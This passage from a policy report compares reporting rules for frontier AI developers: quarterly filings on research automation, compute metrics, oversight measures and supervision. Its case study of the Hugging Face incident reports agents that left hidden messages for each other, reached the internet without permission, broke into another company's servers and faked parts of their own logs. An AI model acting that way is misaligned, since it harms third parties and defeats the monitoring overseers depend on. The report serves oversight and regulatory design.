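The condition on amount and speed is hard to meet. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking them would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour they ran. That might be enough if the agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, but not if they were making decisions throughout.

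An honest company might therefore have to report that it fails part of the test. To encourage such disclosures, the blueprint would bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone. A filing could still become evidence that the company had broken its own safety framework, and could lead to stricter reporting requirements.

The blueprint would also protect a company that found and corrected its own errors in good faith. It would penalize knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records. This is gentler than the rule for banks, which can pay up to $2,000 a day even for an honest mistake. Leniency makes sense while companies have little practice producing the figures. But the blueprint mentions no penalty for a careless error that the company never catches, so a developer with sloppy records would have little reason to improve them. A middle tier of penalties, like the one for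 banks, would solve this.

Most of the filing would stay confidential. Companies would publish summaries only for safety, evaluation, and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would publish combined figures for the industry once a year. If a filing raised concerns, officials could examine the company's internal records themselves or send an accredited private verifier.

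### Why ARI singles out research automation

ARI's blueprint covers five areas of risk, including weapons, hacking and loss of control, but requires quarterly filings on only one, the automation of AI research. It gives three reasons for this.

Automated research could speed up all the other dangers and outpace the government's cycle of setting and checking standards. There is some evidence of a speedup. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. If that pace continued, a two-year cycle designed around the earlier rate would have to cover almost four years' worth of progress at that rate.

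ARI also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the government should set up reporting while people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues are less sure that oversight shrinks. With fewer researchers doing hands-on work, fewer people could spot a mistake. But agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. The filings would help show which effect is stronger. The argument for starting early holds either way, because a baseline would be hard to reconstruct later.

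The last reason is that people disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. This seems the best reason for a quarterly filing in particular, because telling runaway progress from a stall takes a series of figures, while an examiner could find a dangerous system in a single visit.

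### What companies already publish

Anthropic has published something close to ARI's filing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its compute. On November 18, OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The two companies' main figures measure different things.

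| Company and month (2026) | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | 46%, up from 23% in March | Share of tasks handed to agents, each needing two to four hours of human work, that they finished without help |
| OpenAI, October | 35%, up from 13% in March | The same for tasks needing four to eight hours |
| OpenAI, October | $2,400 a day | The median researcher's use of agents, at the prices customers pay |
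| Anthropic, August | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Share of research and development work led by Claude, weighted by human working time |

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% in the table measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the success rate of agents on tasks its researchers gave them, not the share of its research that was automated. If the researchers had given agents only ten such tasks all month and the agents had finished five, the figure would have been 50%. Anthropic's figure is closer to a share of all research. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if Claude did most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

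A success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents if a company gives them more of the tasks they already do well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If a company gave agents equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If it then gave them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68%. As The Rundown AI notes, OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so some of the improvement since March may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

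Dollars are not a much better unit. The median OpenAI researcher's use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but list prices depend on the model. The dollar figure could rise after a switch to a more expensive model, or fall after a price cut, even if the amount of automation stayed the same.

Both companies also rely partly on AI for these measurements. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic's index uses some ratings by Claude. Reading millions of logs by hand would be impractical, but an auditor would want people to check a random sample of the ratings, especially if a model had rated its own work.

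Figures on compute look easier to produce. OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models in August. It reported that, in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed, the chips allocated to those models then fell by 59.2% in a week, while chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A company that can track its chips this closely could probably report the quarterly shares of compute that ARI wants, if someone defined them.

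### The same practice, reported as 6% or 60%

ARI would require companies to report "the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category." This could mean the share of each category's compute or of the company's total compute. It is also unclear whether to count only the compute an agent uses to think and write code, or also the compute used by the experiments it starts, which is a good deal more.

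Suppose two developers each use 1,000 units of compute in a quarter in exactly the same way. Serving customers takes 500 units and the main training runs take 200. Experiments take another 200, of which agents launched 120 without asking anyone. Running the agents takes the last 100, of which 60 went on work without human direction. Depending on the definitions, the autonomous share could be any of these:

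| Compared with | Agents' own running time (60 units) | Also counting experiments they launched (180 units) |
|---|---|---|
| All compute (1,000) | 6% | 18% |
| All research and development (500) | 12% | 36% |
| Research and development without the main training runs (300) | 20% | 60% |

One developer could accurately report 6% and the other 60%. Comparing a single developer's reports over time would not fully solve the problem. If customer demand doubled from 500 to 1,000 units and nothing else changed, a developer that used total compute as the denominator would report a drop from 18% to 12%, even though its agents were doing just as much research on their own.

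To fix this, companies should report amounts and officials should calculate the shares, as bank regulators do with call reports. With all five figures from the example, an official could calculate every percentage in the table.

The share of outputs that people review has a similar weakness. An output could be a single line of code, a finished change to a program or a whole experiment. A company could also report that people reviewed 100% of outputs even if each reviewer had to approve 800 a week, or one every three minutes of a 40-hour week. The filing should therefore include the number of outputs and the hours people spent reviewing them.

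A better test of oversight would be how many mistakes get through it. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, grouped by how closely people checked it. If closely checked work had as many defects as unchecked work, the checking would be accomplishing little. They expect this to take more effort than most of their other measures because companies would have to tag and track the work.

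In all, they propose 14 measures and recommend using several together, since each has weaknesses that the others can offset. They consider these four promising for confidential reports to governments:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model
- the number and severity of attempts by AI systems to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment
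- how the company divides its compute among research activities
- compute spending as a share of all research and development spending, which should rise as machines replace staff

ARI's main measure overlaps with only the third. A list of what agents may do without approval, another of the 14, would take little work to add. Many of these permissions are settings in the company's software, so an examiner could check them directly, and a change in them could trigger the four-day notice.

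### What happens when a figure becomes a limit

ARI mainly wants the figures to inform the government, but others would attach consequences to them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. Under the proposal, a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift resources toward safety work or deploying existing AI. Thresholds also give companies a reason to keep the figures low, whether or not they change anything else.

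A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over a different measure illustrates the problem. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

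In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic with the company's loss figures and three objections. Loss does not capture what models learn in the later reinforcement learning stage. Companies can change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. Limiting loss would also encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

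Good evidence supports the first objection. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it more capable, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Anthropic favors using several measures together, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research.

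ARI's measures could be gamed in the same way. A developer that wanted to report less autonomous work could have an employee click "approve" once an hour and reclassify everything the agents did as supervised. Reporting hours of human review alongside compute would make this easier to spot, because supervised compute would rise sharply while review hours barely changed.

### Secrecy, soft numbers and changing research

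Developers have good reason to keep some of this information from each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." For example, a rival that knew how a developer split its compute between types of experiment could infer which methods were working.

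ARI proposes keeping the filings confidential, protecting them with security suited to their sensitivity, and exempting trade secrets from public records requests. Anthropic's redactions fit this approach quite well, since METR's staff saw the evidence that was withheld from the public. Confidentiality could also make companies more candid. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version, the company thought it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

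The difference was substantive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government with only the public version would have had less reason to investigate whether they had.

The drawback of confidential filing is that outsiders could not check what officials did with the information. The yearly combined figures would help only a little, and they might not protect secrets well. If three companies filed, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined figure for the other two. The companies may also be more willing to publish than ARI assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's view that the urgency of shared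 safety measures outweighed the help OpenAI's loss figures would give its competitors.

A harder problem is that the numbers are uncertain. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was highly uncertain. METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the project and access to internal data, so a government office reading a form would struggle to produce a better estimate.

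ARI deals with this by making auditable measures the core of the filing and treating companies' estimates as supplements. That makes the filing more reliable, but the auditable measures show how much work AI does and how closely people watch it, not whether research is going faster. According to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

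ARI's third reason for the filings is to settle the dispute about runaway progress, and for that officials would also need a measure of results. They could use a capability index like the one METR used, as long as they treated it as a rough estimate. If the compute used for autonomous research tripled in a year while models improved no faster than before, that would suggest the feedback loop was stalling.

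A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If agents run thousands of minor experiments that nobody would have run before, the AI share rises even though people still do everything they used to. Tests of AI capabilities also become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

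ARI expects its program to survive such changes because the statute would fix only the broad categories and leave the details to regulators. That division is sensible only if regulators can revise the details much faster than the 27 months that bank agencies spent on modified loans. When regulators change a definition, they could ask companies to report under both the old and the new one for two quarters, so that officials can tell how much of a jump in the figures came from the new definition and how much from the research.

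## How the rules differ on triggers, timing, checking and secrecy

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test of the rules described so far. It mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it harmed another company but injured no one. Rules that focus on released models or physical harm deal poorly with incidents like this, and OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the break-in to any government.

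### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards and no permission to use the internet. It also reports that, during earlier training runs, agents had started leaving each other messages on May 12 and one had reached the internet on May 26.

The company had several early warnings. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 after an outage, repaired the affected system and resumed testing.

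By July 11 the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, traced the attack to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. They reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios.

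### Which rules required a report

The deadlines in this table count from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, except in the Commerce Department's proposal, which used fixed dates.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Duty to report the attack? | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Never in force | Only if officials asked about it | About August 24, to the Bureau of Industry and Security |
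| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | August 4 if it had qualified, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Probably not | July 23 if it had qualified, to the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties in force, but no enforcement until August 2 | No, according to the Commission in July | July 25 if it had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, to the AI Office |
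| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23; not law | Probably yes | July 23, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, which left only a model's deception of its developer. For that kind, the law also requires a demonstration of higher catastrophic risk, and they doubted that the attack provided one.

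As Arnold and Llerena note, the exclusion in California's AI law covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law differently, as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, and Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, though a court might still doubt that the attack demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. The evidence became public more than two weeks after Snow's statement. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events. A developer should not have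 to show that an incident involved deception or greater danger before reporting it, because the report is supposed to help officials find that out.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so a similar attack in 2027 might go unreported there too.

A European Commission spokesperson said on July 31 that nothing indicated a "serious incident" under the AI Act, so the duty to report had not arisen, according to a Reuters report cited in 李's *Hugging Face并非个案*. This is slightly surprising because the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which applies even if no one is injured. The Commission may have thought the breach too small, or that the Act did not cover a model in testing. It has since demanded more information and is reportedly preparing a formal investigation, so the July statement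 may not be its final view.

OpenAI has sent the Commission at least one incident report, about a different case. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The fact that OpenAI sent a report does not establish whether the Act required it.

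The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the five that would probably have required a report, because it covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt. If an agent reaching the internet without permission counts as a loss of control, the 72-hour reporting period would have started in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that a brief connection during training was a security fault, not a loss of control, and the bill's text would not have settled the dispute.

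### What a quarterly filing would have shown

Suppose OpenAI had also been required to file a quarterly count of the times its models escaped a test environment or used the internet without permission. The first-quarter filing, due April 30 under the banks' timetable, would have shown nothing about these agents because they had not yet started. The second-quarter filing should have included the late-May episodes, the June 27 alert and, if the company knew about it by then, the German website.

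That filing would have been due on July 30, or on July 15 under the Commerce Department's faster timetable. Both dates fall after July 11, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems, so no official could have read the figures in time.

Preparing the filing might have helped more than the filing itself. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. If a reporting period had ended on June 30, someone would have had to ask every team for such episodes and list them together in early July. A manager who saw the May episodes alongside the June alert could have kept the tests from resuming.

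This is only a possibility, because the staff on call had judged the June alert harmless and might have entered it in the form with the same explanation.

The count would also have been incomplete, because a filing in July could have included only what OpenAI's older monitors detected. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication between agents, and attempts to probe their environment, had increased during a training run that helped produce the main model. It found this by rechecking the logs with monitors it had improved after the attack.

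### The rules side by side

This table covers the most regular filing that each rule requires or proposes, and any checks on the company. It includes ARI's proposed filing on research automation.

| Rule | Trigger and frequency | Recipient | Who signs | Who checks | What is public | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank call report | Being an insured bank; quarterly | Federal bank agencies | Finance chief and two or three directors | Examiners, every 12 or 18 months | Nearly everything | Up to $1 million a day, or 1% of assets if less |
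| 2024 Commerce proposal | Training run or cluster above a threshold, current or planned; quarterly | Bureau of Industry and Security | Not specified | Officials, through further questions | Nothing | Those in the Defense Production Act |
| SB 53 | Model and revenue thresholds; every three months or on the company's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody named | Nobody routinely | Not the summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
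| RAISE Act | Much as in California, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Department of Financial Services | Nobody named | The new office, which can make rules | Not the summary | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU Act and code | Release of a high-risk model; updates at least every six months for leading models, with exceptions | AI Office | Nobody named | AI Office, which can test models | Summary of training content | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
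| FRONTIER Act | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds; quarterly | Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody named | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the largest companies | Not the summary | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| ARI proposal | Compute and training cost; quarterly, and after material changes | Government | Not specified | Officials or an accredited verifier | Summaries on safety and oversight | Penalties for knowingly false statements |

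The call report is the only filing in the table that combines a named signer, a routine examination and publication. Publication lets analysts spot odd numbers that an examiner missed.

A signature requirement would be the easiest of the three to add to an AI law. An executive who had to sign a count of escapes would have had a personal reason to ask whether the May episodes were over, although signing would not have stopped the agents.

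### Fixed dates or material events

The Hugging Face case supports the use of event reports, provided the reporting threshold is low enough. If OpenAI had been required to tell officials within four business days whenever a model used the internet without permission, the officials would have heard in early June, more than a month before the attack.

But a threshold that low would produce many reports. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and companies were investigating tens of thousands of lesser episodes by September. Officials who got a separate notice for each episode would soon stop reading them carefully. Company staff writing the notices would also have less time to fix the problem.

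Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest that a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from the authorities, while in many others, including attacks like this one, a company could contain the damage first and report later. If a full report would get in the way, the company could send a short notice first and the details once the incident was over.

They also see a growing case for periodic reports as the most important models stay inside companies. METR and other evaluators argue that fixed dates avoid the rush to finish an assessment before a launch. If a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and no minimum standard applies to the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none. A fixed date removes this incentive only if the law also requires the assessment, which SB 53 does not.

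Strauss and colleagues, who proposed adding AI disclosures to companies' reports to investors, argue that the depth of a disclosure matters more than its frequency. OpenAI's account of the attack supports this. OpenAI reports that the 898 tasks in the hacking test included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board during the attack, which suggests that persistence on apparently impossible tasks was part of the cause. Even frequent reports of the number of escapes would not have revealed this.

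But OpenAI took 36 days after its first announcement to publish that account, and wrote it only because of the attack. A regulator also needs information that might show when to ask for an explanation. A short set of figures can do this because companies can produce it often and a large change stands out.

Different figures could be due on different schedules. The largest US banks send supervisors some reports daily, weekly or monthly. A monthly count of unauthorized internet access, due 15 days after the end of each month, would have reached officials on June 15, almost four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The parts of a filing that change more slowly could stay quarterly, and the long explanations could be yearly.

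### Whether reports are enough without supervisors

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law had been in force for seven months. Even legislators may not know whether companies are submitting a filing if nobody is required to check it.

Wills proposes to solve this with supervision, which would give officials broad access to a company and some freedom in how they respond to what they find. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could offer informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a license.

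The main attraction is that a government would not have to write detailed rules for a technology it does not yet understand. It could learn how the companies work, spread good practices among them and tighten its requirements if the danger grew.

Some supporters of this approach want it to be continuous, with a team assigned to each company. They argue that standard reports and occasional inspections are not enough in an industry that is complex, changes fast and could do great harm. Companies learn what a predictable form covers and arrange their affairs to look good on it, and the risk can change completely between inspections.

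The attack on Hugging Face is a good example for them. No official would have thought to add a question about message boards to a form before the agents invented one. A supervisor who regularly asked researchers what had surprised them that month might have heard about the message board in May.

Continuous supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest US bank groups. Teams of that size at five frontier developers would total 75 to 100 people, at least twice as many as the AI Office had in its evaluation unit in July. Fees could cover the cost, as they often do in finance, but finding enough experts would be harder.

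Supervision can also fail when it has enough staff. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its losses and did too little. At OpenAI, the employees who knew the systems best saw the June alert and let the test continue, and a supervisor who relied on their explanation would probably have agreed. The case for supervision is therefore a reason to keep the figures and add people who can question them. Financial supervisors spend much of their time reading reports, and a common form would help AI supervisors notice when one company's explanation did not fit what other companies were seeing.

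### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to give outsiders internal access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

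OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could make a filing much more trustworthy. An assessor with access to the logs could recount a sample of escape attempts or check whether the company had left out an internal model. METR works at both companies, so it could also notice if they were counting the same thing differently.

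But the comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. A bank cannot choose its examiner, negotiate what the examiner may look at, or end the arrangement. The examiner's agency can also order the bank to change, whereas METR can publish a worrying finding but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an agreed scope can leave out. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They produced valuable evidence about the agents' behavior but could not tell the public whether the company should have stopped the tests in June.

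A law could keep the expertise and remove some of these limits. It could require each large developer to admit an approved assessor, give the assessor the right to see anything behind a filing, and send the unredacted report to the government. The company would still have a say in what was published, but it couldn't limit what the regulator saw.

### Public comparison or a store of secrets

Publishing a bank's figures lets many more people check them than a supervisor could employ. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena note that after the Hugging Face attack, outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, informally did much of the work of analyzing the public facts and identifying what was missing.

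Fairness is another argument for mandatory reporting. When KQED published its report, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Their rivals may have had no such incidents, or may have kept quiet about them. OpenAI's disclosure led to a subpoena from Alabama, a lawsuit from California and questions from the European Commission. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Companies that see this happen learn that staying quiet is safer. If every developer had to publish the same figures on the same day, being honest would put a company at less of a disadvantage.

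Public counts could discourage good monitoring. A developer that watches all its agents closely will find more escapes than one that watches a tenth of them, and journalists would probably call the first one more dangerous. The published figures would have to include how much of its agents' activity each company monitored. Even then, some companies would be tempted to monitor less.

The other danger is theft. A single government office holding details of every frontier developer's training plans, security weaknesses and escaped models would be a prime target for spies and criminals. Wills accepts that supervisors' access to company information creates this risk. OpenAI's experience suggests it is serious, because a government office is unlikely to protect itself much better than a leading AI company. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems during the same episode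 and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Current American rules mostly keep reported information secret. The California Legislature restricted the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know about them. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' assessments and supporting materials from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes legislation.

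Too much secrecy makes reports less useful. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report on a national security risk is of little use if it stays in a state agency that cannot act on it. They want states to be able to share such reports with the federal government, and they note that the EU AI Act allows sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements. But each additional recipient is another place the reports could be stolen from. If all 50 state attorneys general chose to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act, the reports would be only as secure as the least secure office.

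Banking offers a workable compromise, in which call reports are public but examiners' ratings of each bank stay confidential. An AI regulator could publish counts and totals that reveal little about a company's methods, and collect more sensitive figures in confidence. It could leave the most dangerous details, such as how a model defeated a particular safeguard, on the company's own computers, where examiners could read them. Thieves who broke into the regulator's systems would then learn that a developer had recorded 40 escapes, but not how to reproduce one.

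Publishing how a developer splits its compute between research and customers would inform public debate but also help competitors, and there is no obvious way to inform the public without informing competitors too. It seems better to keep such figures confidential at first, since a government can publish them later but cannot make them secret again.

### Capture and arbitrary power

Supervisors who work closely with a company may start to serve its interests instead of the public's, which is known as regulatory capture. Some officials go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Others spend so much time with its staff that they come to see its problems the way the staff do. Both are likely in AI, where companies pay far more than governments and understand the technology better.

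Another weakness of embedded assessors is that they depend on the company for access. An assessor who expects to negotiate a new agreement next year has a reason to keep this year's criticism mild.

Wills replies that a government can attract good people by offering them real authority and a chance to serve the public, and that the risk of capture does not outweigh the benefits of supervision. Such offers do attract some people, but they do not stop them from leaving later. Rotating staff between companies would help, but they would lose some of what they had learned about each one.

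Regular filings provide a more dependable check on regulatory capture. Because Silicon Valley Bank's figures were on file, investigators could later compare what its supervisors knew with what they did. An official who ignores a doubling in escapes takes a greater risk if the number is in a dated public filing than if an employee mentioned it in a meeting. This is another reason the public part should include some figures that could embarrass the regulator.

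The opposite worry is that officials would use their freedom too aggressively or unfairly. Wills admits that broad discretion is in tension with the rule of law, and that companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors could also hold back useful products, or gradually extend their work into areas that other regulators handle better. There was already reason for this worry in 2026, because the defense secretary had threatened Anthropic with emergency powers when it refused some military uses of its models. An administration that could also delay a company's releases, for reasons it kept confidential, would have an easier way to punish that company.

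Wills would limit this by restricting supervision to the most capable systems and the most serious risks, and by having officials start with mild measures. Those limits depend on the officials' own restraint. Legal limits, such as the expiry dates and court review that the FRONTIER Act applies to emergency orders, are safer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, describes the bill's rulemaking power as narrow and subject to public notice and comment.

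It helps to separate the power to collect information from the power to restrict models, because an unnecessary question takes up some staff time while an unjustified ban could cost a company billions of dollars. A legislature could therefore give officials wide access to information but require much stronger evidence, written reasons and court review before they restrict a model.

A standard form also slightly limits officials' discretion, because every company has to answer the same questions. Officials could still send extra questions to a company they disliked, but the company could show a court that none of its competitors had received them.

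## What a standard quarterly filing could contain

No government has written a standard reporting form for frontier AI developers. The form described here is an illustration based on the laws, bills and proposals covered so far and on earlier suggestions about what developers should report.

Kolt and colleagues proposed a detailed scheme in 2024 that sorts information by who should receive it. Details of training runs, hardware and uses would go only to governments. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports. Their examples on hacking and biological weapons range from the locations of data centers to all the biology papers in the training data. Most of the items are descriptions and lists instead of defined figures, so two companies could follow the scheme and still send reports that nobody could compare.

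Later proposals focused more on models used inside companies. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggested that companies could share information about these models in exchange for access to energy and help with security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a template. It would have a developer explain why its riskiest internal model is safe to use, and update that explanation within 14 days if something undermines it. A quarterly report would serve as a backstop, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

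Companies can already produce much of this material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. The form below covers some of the same subjects in figures.

| Schedule | Main lines | Nearest existing rule or proposal |
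|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute | Chip-hours available, owned and rented; chip-hours used for training, research, internal use and customers; idle chip-hours | Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which covered large clusters but not their use |
| 2. Training runs | Runs above 10^25 operations that the company planned, started, finished or stopped; operations and chip-hours for each stage | The same proposal, and the EU's notice at 10^25 operations |
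| 3. Models held | Every frontier model, released or not; date of first internal use; versions with safeguards removed | The EU's list of models with systemic risk |
| 4. Evaluations | Test, version, date and model; result, number of attempts and warning threshold; who ran the test | The Model Report in the EU code of practice |
| 5. Internal use | Actions models can take without approval; outputs produced and reviewed; compute for experiments that agents launched | SB 53's quarterly summary and ARI's proposal |
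| 6. Incidents | Incidents open at the start, new, closed and open at the end; near misses; agent-hours and the share monitored | Incident reports in California and the EU |
| 7. Security and control | People and AI agents able to copy model weights; fewest people needed to authorize unrestricted use of the strongest model | The EU code's measures against insider threats |

Executives would sign the filing, and software would check the arithmetic, as with call reports.

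### Compute and training runs

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. A developer with 230,000 chips has about 508 million chip-hours in a 92-day quarter. It would have to assign each chip-hour to training, research experiments, internal use, customers or idle time, so moving compute out of one category would make another larger. Developers would list each type of chip separately because a newer chip can do much more work in an hour.

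The schedule has to cover owned chips as well as rented ones. Before its stock market listing, the Chinese developer Z.ai published what it paid outside suppliers for research compute, but Epoch AI points out that this left out the cost of hardware Z.ai owned. A developer's mix of owned and rented chips can also change. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers.

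Dividing compute by purpose is harder than counting chips because the same chips might serve customers during the day and run the company's own agents at night. An experiment that goes well might also become the first part of a product's training. Companies could assign each job to a category when it starts and report any later change on a separate line. They already make rough divisions like this. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that Anthropic divided a half-year compute bill of $8.9 billion. Most went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

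Cloud bills are a good check on the number of rented chips. Suppose the developer reports renting 150,000 chips for the quarter. That is 331 million chip-hours, which should cost about $662 million at $2 each. If the invoices came to $800 million, the developer would have to explain the other $138 million. That money could have bought 69 million chip-hours, most of the 83 million used in the earlier example's 35-day training run.

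Electricity use is a rougher check on owned chips. If each of the other 80,000 drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would use about 247 million kilowatt-hours in the quarter. A much higher meter reading would suggest unreported hardware. An auditor couldn't tell from bills or meters what the chips were doing, and so would also need a sample of the software logs that record each job.

A threshold of 10^25 operations for the training-run schedule would include the large experiments that the Commerce Department's proposal would have missed. A run could count as planned once the company had reserved chips for it, which is easier to verify than a manager's intentions. A company could still split one run into several by pausing it and restarting from a saved copy, so the form could treat runs as one if each continues training the weights left by the last. Every finished run should then have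 an entry in the list of models or a note that the company deleted the result.

### Counting one model's compute

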